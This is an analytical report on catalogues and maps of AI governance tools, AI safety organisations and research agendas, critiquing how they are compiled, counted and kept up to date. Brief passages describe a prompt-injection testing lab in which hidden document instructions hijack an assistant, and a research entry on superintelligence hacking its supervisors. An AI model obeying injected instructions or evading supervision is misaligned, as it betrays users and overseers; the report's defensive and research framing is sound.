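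The portfolio launched with 14 case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. It had 72 after a later update, according to Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques*. The government website's index of these entries, *Document type*, listed 75 in June 2026, so the portfolio has hardly grown since that update.

Organisations write their own case studies. CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) invited submissions from all sectors by email. Before the launch, techUK had gathered examples with an online form, *AI Assurance case studies*, which said CDEI staff would "sift and quality assure" the answers for their relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's proposed principles for regulating AI. A technique could meet these criteria even if it was useless.

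DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that inclusion is not an endorsement. It sorts its entries by eight types of technique, including bias audits, performance testing, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement) and certification (an independent body attesting that a product has met objective standards). The portfolio recommends such independent checks to readers but does not require them for its own entries.

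It still has two advantages over the OECD catalogue. A case study should describe a real use of a technique, so it tells the reader more than a product page does. The template also has a heading for limitations, which buyers can plan around. For example, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* says that its approach needs a lot of organisational capacity and depends on suppliers who may not want to share information with a government customer.

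However, submitters decide how frank to be, and some have products or services to sell. Carruthers (2023), writing for the AI assurance company Advai, reported that eight of its use cases were in the portfolio and said that their inclusion "underscores our commitment to responsible AI". If all eight are still there, Advai accounts for about a ninth of the collection.

### A map with blank entries

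"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's term for protecting users of online platforms from abuse and illegal material. *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape* is a browsable map of 52 tools for this work. The tools include programs that compare uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, screens where human moderators review posts, and filters for what people type into language models. The committee behind the map calls it a "living map".

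Thirteen of the 52 entries have the text "No description provided yet" instead of a description, including entries for products from the moderation companies Checkstep and Hive. A reader can learn from these entries only that a tool exists and roughly what kind it is.

The other descriptions vary widely. Meta's PDQ is described as a "perceptual hash algorithm for images", which is accurate and useful to an engineer. Lasso Moderation is advertised as protecting "your brand" by "tackling 99% of content moderation tasks", with no indication of who measured the 99% or on what. TrustedExecBench sounds like a benchmark, but its entry describes a security gateway. Llama Guard has its own entry, and so does Purple Llama, which includes Llama Guard.

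Leaving a field blank is at least honest, and it may be less harmful than the 99% claim, because nobody will choose a product because of a blank field. The committee plans to reclassify every tool by what it does, when it acts and how it affects users. That would make the map easier to search but would not show which filters work.

| Catalogue | Does the tool exist? | Does it do what its description says? | Does it reduce risk? |
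|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Largely checked: a link is compulsory and staff review submissions | Not tested | Not tested |
| DSIT | Partly checked: staff sifted case studies for relevance | Not tested, though submitters list limitations | Not tested |
| *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape* | A committee selects the tools | No sign of testing | No sign of testing |

### Unsuitable methods in official tools

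Researchers not involved in compiling the catalogues have studied whether such tools work. Most of their studies date from 2023 and 2024, before the recent growth in software for AI agents, so they are best read as historical evidence. They cover fairness, transparency and auditing far more than the dangers of highly capable models.

*Risky Analysis*, by Kaye and Dixon (2023) of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, is the study that bears most directly on the OECD. It compared AI governance tools published by governments and international bodies with academic research on the methods the tools used. Andrews gives the sample as 18 tools, from places including Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana and Singapore. The study found that more than 38% of the tools, which would be seven of the 18, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that scholars had shown to be problematic.

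One of the three methods is the four-fifths rule, which US officials adopted in 1978 to detect discrimination in hiring. Suppose a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is a warning sign because it is below four fifths. US employment officials have cautioned against relying on this rule alone, even in hiring. Kaye and Dixon found it in software used outside employment and outside the United States, where the 80% threshold has no special standing.

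The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain why a model gave a particular answer. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats each input to the model as a player and the model's output as the winnings. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, the income of a neighbourhood might contribute +0.92 to a prediction and the age of its houses −0.22.

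These numbers are less exact than they look, because the modeller decides which inputs to count separately, and that decision can change every input's share. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its scores meant.

LIME makes random changes to one input, records how the model's answers change and fits a simple model to the results. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same input will give a different explanation. Both methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, usually for a single decision, so they can mislead people who want to know how the whole system behaves.

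The 38% figure is the share of tools that mentioned at least one of the methods, even in passing, so it is not a failure rate. One example Andrews cites from the report is an Indian policy paper that referred briefly to SHAP and LIME. A tool could also recommend SHAP for a suitable purpose. VentureBeat's headline, *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, therefore overstates the finding. The article does raise a fair worry about conflicts of interest, since Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the measuring tools and also build many of the systems those tools are used to measure.

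Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 items in the OECD catalogue that used or recommended the problematic methods, while Andrews reports 15. Andrews's figure may include three tools that refer to the four-fifths rule, with SHAP and LIME accounting for the other 12. Both figures are minimum counts from a large catalogue, so they don't show what share of its entries have the problem.

Kaye and Dixon argue that anyone who hosts a catalogue is a gatekeeper with some responsibility for quality. They suggest that hosts borrow from ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, by checking tools repeatedly and correcting what fails. Dixon had helped to create the OECD catalogue.

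Perset replied that the OECD knew of these concerns, agreed with them, and was working on a way for people to notify it of problems. Entry pages have since included links for modifying a tool's details and adding a use case, but neither is clearly a way to warn other readers. In later comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum was still asking for a repeatable way to test governance tools.

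A recent entry suggests that the problem continued after the reply. In November 2026 the OECD listed a bias-auditing tool for beginners that compares approval rates between groups and reports the difference. In the hiring example above, the result would be 15 percentage points. This measure is closely related to the four-fifths rule. Beginners are the users most likely to need guidance on when a gap in approval rates is the right thing to measure, but the tool's description has none.

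### What auditors could find, and what they trusted

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems between August 2022 and September 2023. They started with audit studies, news articles and existing lists, then searched Google and GitHub for more tools in categories that seemed to have few. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them at companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits.

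They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them.

| Stage of the audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn, which measures bias |
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
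| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
| Getting access through the company | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS, which charts datasets |

The figures add up to 412, so some tools must appear at more than one stage. The paper's summary table has slightly higher numbers, including 194 for standards and 126 for performance. Either way, an auditor had far more tools for deciding what to measure and measuring it (about 300) than for acting on the results (15).

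The 184 standards tools include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, which make up nearly a fifth of everything in the survey. Many people would not call these documents tools. Only 8% of the standards tools came with any code or data.

The auditors interviewed had plenty of tools to download but often lacked data. One said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and Ojewale and colleagues found no tools made for that job. Journalists wrote their own programs to collect information from websites, and these programs broke constantly. Auditors also faced legal danger. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated.

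Some interviewees doubted the methods in the tools they did have. An auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods". SHAP was the most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub. The OECD selects projects by stars and forks, which would favour SHAP over a sounder method that fewer people had heard of.

The explainability tools most needed inspection but were also harder to inspect, because about 42% of them were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools. Ojewale and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make a bad practice look legitimate. A tool can help with this even if it works as described, for example by accurately measuring the performance of software that supposedly predicts criminality from faces.

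Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards the English-speaking world. Several of them are auditors, and they recruited interviewees through their own networks, so the complaints may reflect one professional circle. This bias is less likely to explain the shortage of tools for communicating results, because they searched for more examples in the categories with few tools.

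### Who has tested the tools

The newest of these studies, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), recorded whether each tool's makers had tested it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, searched two academic databases and narrowed 1,313 papers to 226 tools. They left out very narrow techniques and pure statements of principle, which made up so much of the audit survey. They labelled each tool by the people it serves and the stage of an AI system's life it addresses.

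Only 82 of the 226 tools, or 36.3%, came with evidence of validation. (The paper gives the number without validation as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its percentage.) Even a made-up case study or a test that the code ran counted as validation, so the share of tools with good evidence that they do what they claim must be smaller. However, makers or outsiders may have tested some tools after publication, which the review would not have caught.

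Of the 82 validated tools, 78% served developers, 54% served designers, 18% served organisational leaders and 11% served end users. Just under 10% (eight tools) served the communities that AI systems affect. Some tools served more than one group. Many of the tools for affected communities work only after the system is in use, when the harm may already have happened. One example is a browser extension that helps people see who may be targeting them with political adverts.

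These percentages count only validated tools, so a low figure could mean that few tools exist for a group or that nobody tested the ones that do. Kuehnert and colleagues report that tools for end users and affected communities are also sparse in the full set of 226, so the shortage is probably real, at least in the academic literature. Their search would miss products that companies sell without writing a paper.

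Sorting errors are hard to avoid in work like this. Two authors independently labelled a small subset and agreed closely, then divided the rest between them. Even so, their table of validated example tools includes *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as a review of other people's tools.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined what kind of evidence makers offered for their tools, when they offered any. They began with 243 tools and excluded 98 that were unavailable, too abstract, too narrow or off the subject. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 for variety, then analysed 37 publications about them.

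They distinguish three qualities that evaluators often conflate. *Usability* is how easily people can use a tool. *Efficacy* is whether it can produce the intended result under ideal conditions. *Effectiveness* is whether using it causes the intended change in a real setting. Efficacy corresponds roughly to the claim that a tool does what its description says, and effectiveness to the claim that it reduces risk.

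Most of the 37 publications dealt with usability, and only four discussed effectiveness directly. In a typical evaluation, one person tried the software on a practice dataset, such as 1994 US census records, and reported how it went. In one evaluation, almost half the participants, using the tool alone, could not correctly interpret what a model had done.

Usability tests like these don't show whether a tool will change anything at work. Berman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who finds it easy to document a dataset during a study but can't get a manager to allow time for it on the job. Ease of use can even work against a tool's purpose, because some tools are meant to make developers stop and reconsider what they are doing.

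The sample was small, and Berman and colleagues chose it for breadth, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They read only public documents. Companies may hold better evidence privately, but a buyer or regulator can't use it either.

### What a better check would take

Berman and colleagues take the What Works Clearinghouse as a model. The US Department of Education set it up to assess the quality of studies on teaching programmes, so that schools can see which programmes have good evidence behind them. Its reviewers judge other people's trials without having to run their own.

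This would partly address Perset's point about capacity. The OECD could not test every tool, but it could add a field for independent evaluations and say plainly when there were none. Users would then know which tools lacked an evaluation, and vendors would have a reason to pay for a proper test. The main difficulty is that software changes faster than a school curriculum, so a careful trial of one version may be a poor guide to the version a company installs a year later. Many makers of these tools also have trouble paying for any trial.

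The OECD added the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab to its catalogue in November 2026. The tool tests whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack an AI assistant. It runs five attacks against a mock customer-support agent on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences, for a total of 75 combinations. A script grades each trial by whether the attack caused harm or was only attempted.

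A vendor of one of those defences could report the defence's score in one line of an OECD entry. The score would be evidence that the defence works on a mock agent. The defence might still not reduce risk, because a customer that feels protected may give its real agent access to more documents, accounts and money.

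## Maps and directories of organisations

Someone who wants a job, a grant or a research partner needs a list of organisations more than a list of tools. Most organisations have a website, so it is usually easy to confirm that they exist. It is harder to decide what counts as one organisation and whether its work counts as AI safety, and to find out whether anybody still works there.

### The AISafety.com map

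Rice's *AI Watch* dates Søren Elverlin's pictorial map of the AI safety community to September 2017. Elverlin bought the AISafety.com domain the same year and now leads the project that runs the site. The site's current map developed from a different one, launched in 2023 with money from Nonlinear's bounty. Its makers kept the entries in a public spreadsheet, and anyone could suggest a change by commenting on it, filling in a form or posting in a Discord channel.

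According to *Interactive AI Governance Map*, Nonlinear also paid for a companion map of AI governance groups, and the map's makers drew on the first map and a spreadsheet about funding.

Bryce Robertson, project manager of AISafety.com, announced the second version of the main map on 15 April 2025 in *Map of AI Safety v2*. The map has 16 categories, each with its own area, and the same entries appear below it as a searchable list. On 25 March 2026 the list had about 310 entries. Many belong to several categories, so the table counts each entry under the first category given.

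| First category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Governance, strategy, advocacy or forecasting | 74 |
| Funding or research support | 58 |
| Conceptual or empirical research | 57 |
| Training or career support | 52 |
| Blogs, newsletters, podcasts or video | 47 |
| Other resources | 15 |
| Capabilities research (building more powerful AI) | 9 |

If second and third categories are included, 66 entries, or about a fifth of the map, have a label for conceptual or empirical research. Citing the map as evidence of 300 organisations doing technical safety research would therefore overstate the number by a factor of nearly five. There are also fewer separate organisations than entries, because AISafety.com has six entries for its own pages and the Center on Long-Term Risk has separate entries for its research, fund and fellowship.

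The written rules for inclusion are stricter than what the map includes. *AI Safety World* requires an organisation to aim to reduce existential risk, to have produced at least one output, such as a paper or a piece of infrastructure, and to be active and likely to produce more. New groups can get an exception if their founders have a good record, which mostly helps training programmes, because their first output takes a long time. An organisation that does little except run one training programme or media channel should appear only once.

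The present map does not follow the written criteria closely. It includes DeepSeek, which its entry describes only as a Chinese lab that develops and releases large language models. It also includes Paul Christiano's blog, which it notes is no longer active but has a good archive. Neither inclusion is unreasonable, since newcomers benefit from seeing which companies build the most powerful systems, and old posts can still be worth reading. But a reader who relied on the criteria would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek aims to reduce existential risk.

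The separate category for capabilities research partly solves this problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have labels for both capabilities and empirical research, while DeepSeek and xAI have only the capabilities label. The map has no equivalent label for groups whose work is of doubtful value or relevance. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes a "graveyard" for closed projects, which is better than deleting them because visitors can check whether somebody has already tried an idea.

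According to AISafety.com's *About us*, the whole site has one full-time and one part-time employee, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Before that funding, it depended on volunteers and Elverlin's own money. The map's entry for the fund describes it as the second-largest funder in AI safety. This may well be correct, but the entry gives no figures and the fund pays the maintainers' salaries.

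### A database of people

For AI Watch, Rice starts by looking for people who have published something new about AI safety, or a good original summary, and accepts blog posts and substantial comments as well as papers. An organisation qualifies if it states an interest in AI safety, preferably with some output, or if someone with such an interest says its work is relevant. According to AI Watch's *About* page, Rice left out funders because another website was due to cover them.

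Contributors collect names from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and archived copies of old websites, then type them into text files that load into a database. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch* reproduces their instructions, which include several checks for mistakes. One finds people at the same organisation who share a surname, because "Alex" and "Alexander" are often the same person entered twice. Another finds anyone who seems to hold two current jobs at one organisation, which usually means someone forgot to enter an end date. The code and data are in the public domain, so outsiders can copy them and run the checks.

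The version dated 16 June 2024 listed 155 organisations, but the true number was a little lower because the University of Oxford (also listed as "Oxford University"), the Australian National University and the University of Montreal each appeared twice. One organisation had seven people and no name. The list for the Center for Human-Compatible AI included both "Beth Barnes" and "Elizabeth Barnes", a duplicate that the surname check should catch.

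The database also had 9,061 positions. The lists of people under the 155 organisations add up to only about 2,060 names, so most of the 9,061 probably belong to Org Watch, a sister site that covers work outside AI safety and uses the same database. Even 2,060 is too high as a count of safety researchers. For companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tries to add only safety staff, but adds everyone if safety staff cannot be separated from the rest. OpenAI has 363 people on the list, many more than any other organisation. Estimates of the field's staff that start from lists like this one include the same overcount.

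Unlike a map, AI Watch keeps past positions, so a user can see where people went after an institute closed or a team broke up. Listing individuals raises privacy concerns that hardly arise with organisations. Rice's loose policy is to remove someone who has a good reason, such as a new career in mental health, but only if the information is not easy to find elsewhere.

### A list built to test a suspicion

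In *AI Civil Society Database*, Bernholz and Blake of Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab hypothesised that a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new organisations for "trustworthy" or "safe" AI. They also suspected that an unusual number of these organisations were hybrids, meaning clusters of bodies with different names and legal forms but the same founders, funders or staff.

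They searched the websites of organisations and funders, along with news articles, mostly between July and November 2023. An organisation qualified if it claimed to research or develop tools to make AI safe, responsible, trustworthy or ethical. This rule is much wider than the one for the AISafety.com map.

If the hypotheses are right, a count of organisations overstates the number of independent groups. Ten organisations with the same funder and overlapping boards may send a government ten submissions that make the same argument. Bernholz and Blake do not say in their description of the database whether the hypotheses are right, but they will email the data to anyone who asks.

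Their method makes the first hypothesis easier to confirm than it should be. A funder's website lists the groups it funds, so searching these sites will find organisations that share funders more easily than those that don't. A fair test would compare the groups found through funders with those found in other ways.

AI Watch also provides some evidence of links between organisations. It lists 199 people with positions at two or more organisations, including Paul Christiano, who has ten. But these positions include former jobs, board seats and university posts, so a researcher who moved from Oxford to OpenAI would count as a link between the two even if the organisations had no other connection.

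### Confidence scores

Unlike the other lists, the directory on the website Failure First has two ratings for each organisation, which show how confident the compilers are that it belongs there and that its details are correct. Each organisation's page also gives the date of the last check. A cautious reader could ignore everything with a low rating.

Failure First counts 117 organisations in 16 countries in its directory, *AI Safety Organisations*, but some of the entries are questionable. One is joint work on testing for deceptive AI, described in its entry as "not a standalone org". Another duplicates Redwood Research, and the compilers kept it as a record of the duplication. A French company that makes AI for healthcare is included "only because user requested", which reads like a chatbot's reply and suggests that a language model did some of the compiling. Seventeen entries carry the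 same warning that someone may still need to verify the organisation's mission.

The directory's 16 location labels cover only 11 countries, because one label is "International", three refer to France, and the United States and Belgium have two each.

A high confidence rating does not guarantee accuracy. Failure First's *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)* gives its data about the map a high confidence rating but dates the map's establishment to 2022, a year before its launch. It gives a low rating for whether the map belongs on the list, which is sensible because a map does no safety work of its own. Failure First's *Volunteer Projects Directory (AISafety.com)* has the same low rating and notes that a stricter list of organisations might exclude the directory. Both entries have the same verification date, 22 March 2026, so the compilers may have checked many entries together, or just dated them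 without checking.

### Counting firms for industrial policy

The British government counts AI assurance firms because it wants the industry to grow. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) combined a large industry survey with expert interviews, public focus groups and an economic analysis. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, of which 84 were specialists. The count therefore includes firms that mainly do something else.

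BCS's *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from the professional body for computing, reports that the 524 firms employed about 12,572 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. The specialists made up 16% of the firms but accounted for about £360 million, over a third of the value. A 2023 analysis had found only 17 specialists. The industry may have grown fivefold that quickly, but a broader definition or a more thorough search would have produced the same result.

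The 2024 estimate of 524 companies is still in use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans to develop the market, and Whittaker's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* summarises the roadmap's account of that market as "over 524 companies". The word "over" makes the estimate sound like a confirmed minimum.

The number of organisations in an inventory depends heavily on how it defines the field, as a study of a neighbouring industry shows. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counts 93 specialist providers of software security and 867 partial providers, such as IT consultancies that offer it among other services. The total is therefore 93 or 960, depending on whether partial providers are included. About half of the partial providers are micro-businesses, the smallest size class, so a search that concentrated on well-known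 companies would miss many of them.

The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* surveyed firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Some of the firms found through desk research turned out, when contacted, not to provide the relevant services. The maintainers of AI Watch and the AISafety.com map rely mostly on public information, so they are less likely to discover such mistakes. Contacting every organisation would be slow, but contacting a random sample of 30 would give a rough idea of how many entries are wrong.

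### Estimating what a list leaves out

A survey can show that an entry is wrong, but finding out how many organisations are missing takes a different method. Ecologists use a simple one to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

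Two lists of organisations can take the place of the two catches. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of entries on each list, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n₂, is an estimate of the first list's coverage, n₁ / N. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one list has 120 organisations, another has 80, and 60 are on both. Three quarters of the second list appear on the first, so the first list probably covers about three quarters of the field. The estimated total is 120 × 80 / 60, or 160. Together the lists contain 140 different organisations (120 + 80 − 60), so about 20 are on neither.

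This method is valid only if the compilers worked independently. Suppose the second compiler had copied 40 of the 80 entries from the first list and found the other 40 alone. Three quarters of the entries found alone, or 30, would also be on the first list. The overlap would then be 70, and the estimate would fall to about 137, although the real total was still 160. If the compiler had copied all 80, the overlap would be 80 and the estimate 120. The first list would then seem complete, even though the second provided no information about its completeness.

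Compilers in this field copy a lot from each other. The governance map grew out of the AI safety map. Failure First includes the AISafety.com map for "coverage tracking", which presumably means its compilers compare their list with it. Any estimate from those two lists would probably be too low.

Independent compilers can produce the same error if they all notice the same famous organisations. Every list will include OpenAI, but all of them may miss a three-person group in Nairobi. The shared prominent entries make the overlap large, so the formula underestimates how many organisations are missing.

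Missed matches push the estimate the other way. AI Watch lists Open Philanthropy under that name, but the map uses its new name, Coefficient Giving. Missing ten of the 60 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 160 to 192.

AI Watch lists 155 organisations and the AISafety.com map lists 310, with about 30 in common after allowing for changes of name. The capture-recapture formula (155 × 310 / 30) therefore estimates a total of about 1,600 AI safety organisations, which is not believable. The lists cover different things. The map includes podcasts and summer schools, which AI Watch doesn't count as organisations. In AI Watch, 81 of the organisations have only one listed person, usually an academic at a university that does little work on AI safety.

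AI Watch has 24 organisations with at least 20 listed people, and 18 of them are on the map. The six missing organisations include the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and the General AI Challenge, which was a competition. The map therefore seems to cover nearly all of the large organisations that are still active and relevant. Of the 81 organisations with one listed person, at most a few are on the map. Most of the 81 would not qualify for it, so this is weak evidence of how many small safety groups the map omits.

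A better estimate would need two lists that use the same definition, made by people who had not seen each other's work. One team might search grant databases while another searched the affiliations on research papers. Even then, the estimated total would probably be too low, because well-funded groups are likely to publish more papers and so appear on both lists.

### Who is hard to find

Language and location affect all of these lists. At least 70 of Failure First's 117 entries are American or British, and none are from China, India, Africa or Latin America. The AISafety.com map has wider coverage, including an Argentine research group, a Filipino training organisation, a Spanish-language website and four entries based in China. Two of its entries offer free accommodation in Blackpool, England, but only one entry's description mentions Africa.

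Some of this imbalance is real, because a large part of the field is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but the rules for inclusion add to it. "Existential risk" is a term used by a mostly English-speaking community, and a laboratory in Seoul or Shenzhen could do similar work on making models reliable without using the phrase. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the AISafety.com home page, describes the site's lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI", which would give such a laboratory little reason to submit an entry.

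Compilers also tend to miss people outside the communities they follow. Rice pays attention to how often a name comes up on Facebook and on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and so could overlook someone who has done years of relevant work but publishes in Japanese journals and never posts on either. Suggestion forms help only a little, because the people who use them have already found the site.

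For example, a reader asked why a list used to estimate the field's size left out Good Ancestors in Australia and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The compiler replied that neither had come up in the search and agreed to add them. Both are on the AISafety.com map, so comparing the two lists would have revealed the omission, but it would also have made them less independent.

Bernholz and Blake are more open about this problem than most compilers. A "decision rules" column in their database explains how they treated websites in other languages, organisations in China and Russia, and groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on existential risk. A user who disagrees with a rule can at least see where it applied. Other compilers could add such a column with little effort.

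### Decay and upkeep

Groups close, merge and change names, but Failure First marks all 117 of its entries as active. The list apparently includes the US government's AI testing body twice, once as founded in 2024 and once under the name it took in 2025.

Old information also remains on other people's sites. A directory of civic technology still lists the AISafety.com map under its former web address and marks the project as possibly inactive, although the maintainers had updated the map within the week before a copy of the home page was saved in spring 2026. The page with the map's inclusion criteria also still tries to load the map from the old address. Outdated entries like these can put people off a project that is doing well.

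The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, now has a notice that active maintenance ended in May 2026. Such a notice takes almost no effort to add, and readers can use it to work out which facts to check again. Without one, an unmaintained site can look the same as a maintained one for years.

A list's front page doesn't always show how old the list is. AI Watch was still being edited in January 2026, but it had 138 unresolved issues at the time. Its main funder was paying mostly for updates to organisations already on the list, and Rice was offering new contributors "little or no pay". This arrangement keeps old entries fairly accurate but misses new organisations, and a reader who checks a few familiar names will not notice. Bernholz and Blake promise continuous updates, but they did most of their research before the end of 2023, and many groups have started since.

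The maintainers of the AISafety.com map plan to check for broken links every month and review the whole map every three months. A broken link is a good sign that a project has ended, but a website can stay online long after the staff have left, so the quarterly review matters more. After one user nearly missed the "last updated" dates on the site's pages, Robertson moved them to just below each page's title.

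## Yearly reviews of research agendas

An up-to-date map of organisations may not show that people have changed what they work on. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can name, and gave the research lower priority. A student planning a doctorate on sparse autoencoders would have needed a list that tracks research agendas.

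The case for listing research agendas rather than organisations is strongest for large companies. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, OpenAI has no public alignment agenda. Yet the review lists papers by OpenAI staff under written rules for models, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on. If so, readers would learn little from an entry for "OpenAI" about which ideas its researchers are pursuing.

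Several papers can form one agenda because they share methods or aims, or because of the people behind them. Arb Research calls this last factor "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", which is vague but realistic, because some lines of work are connected mainly by one person. The review's entry for "Brainlike-AGI Safety", for example, lists only Steve Byrnes and an estimated one to five FTEs.

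Because a paper can belong to several agendas, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is listed under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training). This helps readers who browse, but adding up the papers under each agenda would count some papers more than once.

Counting the agendas can also mislead. The review has 14 entries for interpretability and two for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Part of that difference is real, but part comes from how finely the reviewers divided each subject. They say that the interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean" and that the model psychology section collects whatever people happen to be doing.

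### From charity comparisons to Shallow Reviews

The best-known earlier series is the literature review and charity comparison that Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, published every year from 2016 to 2021. It was arranged by organisation because its readers were donors. It reviewed each group's output and compared the groups as places to donate.

The Shallow Reviews began in 2023 and are aimed more at researchers. The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, is by technicalities and Stag (both forum names) and colleagues.

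The series grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research gives two reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the total from 300 to only 360 in 2025. Most of the other 440 links probably come from looking harder, so the totals are a poor measure of the field's growth.

The categories have also changed. The main division used to be between controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025 it became a division between "black-box" work, which deals with how a model behaves, and "white-box" work, which examines what happens inside it. The reviewers also made the agendas "less charisma-based" and grouped them more by type of solution. They describe the taxonomy as specific to its year. Anyone comparing editions to see which agendas are growing has to check whether an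 agenda grew or the reviewers moved its boundary.

### How the reviewers built the 2025 edition

For the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, the reviewers collected links from:

- papers on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all posts about AI on the related forum LessWrong
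- link collections kept by four people who follow the field
- conference and workshop pages, and a year of casual reading on Twitter

Searching for "alignment" alone also returned unrelated papers on indexing sequences, which the reviewers had to filter out. The narrower phrases avoid this problem but miss papers that use other vocabulary. Someone who writes about "robustness" or "dependable systems" would be included only if they were one of the 120 researchers or if people who already follow the field noticed them. The method is therefore much better at finding new work by known researchers than at finding unfamiliar ones.

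The reviewers' methods section gives two totals for the links they collected, more than 2,000 and about 3,300. About 700 of these made it into the review, which is about a third or a fifth, depending on which total is right. The introduction gives a figure of 800 instead. The outputs listed under all the agendas and companies add up to a little over 800, so the introduction's figure may include repeats that the figure of 700 excludes.

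The reviewers used language models to discard irrelevant links and suggest a research agenda for each of the rest. The models made systematic omissions, so people went through a cautiously filtered list by hand and reclassified the papers. The reviewers also tried automatic clustering and having a model revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, but neither worked well.

The team divided about 70 agendas among its members and spent roughly two hours on each. That comes to about 150 hours, or less than 12 minutes for each listed paper or post, even if the reviewers did nothing else in that time. They can't have read most of the papers closely, and they don't claim to. They call the review "shallow" in its title and describe "skimming papers, staring at long lists".

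Outside readers made up for some of this. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The acknowledgements thank 34 people by name, including Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy, who each lead an agenda in the review. Such experts are the most likely to catch factual mistakes but less likely to suggest that their own agenda deserves harsher criticism, so this form of checking shares some weaknesses of self-submission.

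### One entry in full

In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The table shows the whole entry, combining the *Weak-to-strong generalization* page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website with the fuller version in the forum post. The theory of change, or how the work is supposed to make AI safer, is in slightly different words.

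| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Use weaker models to supervise stronger models and give them feedback |
| Theory of change | Find techniques that supervise superior models better than reinforcement learning from human feedback does; track whether they fail as models improve; keep stronger systems aligned by amplifying weak oversight and measuring where it breaks |
| General approach | Engineering |
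| Target case | Average |
| Alignment problem | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors |
| See also | White-box safety; Supervising AIs improving AIs |
| Some of the researchers | Nora Belrose, David D. Baek, Joshua Engels |
| Critiques | *Super(ficial)-alignment*; *Can we safely automate alignment research?* |
| Funded by | Lab funders, Eleuther funders |
| Estimated FTEs | 2–20 |
| Outputs | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*; *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*; *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |

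A newcomer could learn a lot from an entry in two minutes. The theory of change and the critiques are the most valuable fields, because a reader could not tell from a list of papers alone why anyone thinks the approach could work or why others doubt it. None of the databases, catalogues and maps in the earlier sections includes both fields.

The other fields need more careful reading. "Target case" is the reviewers' guess at how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. Their key defines optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases, but not "average", which this entry and many others use.

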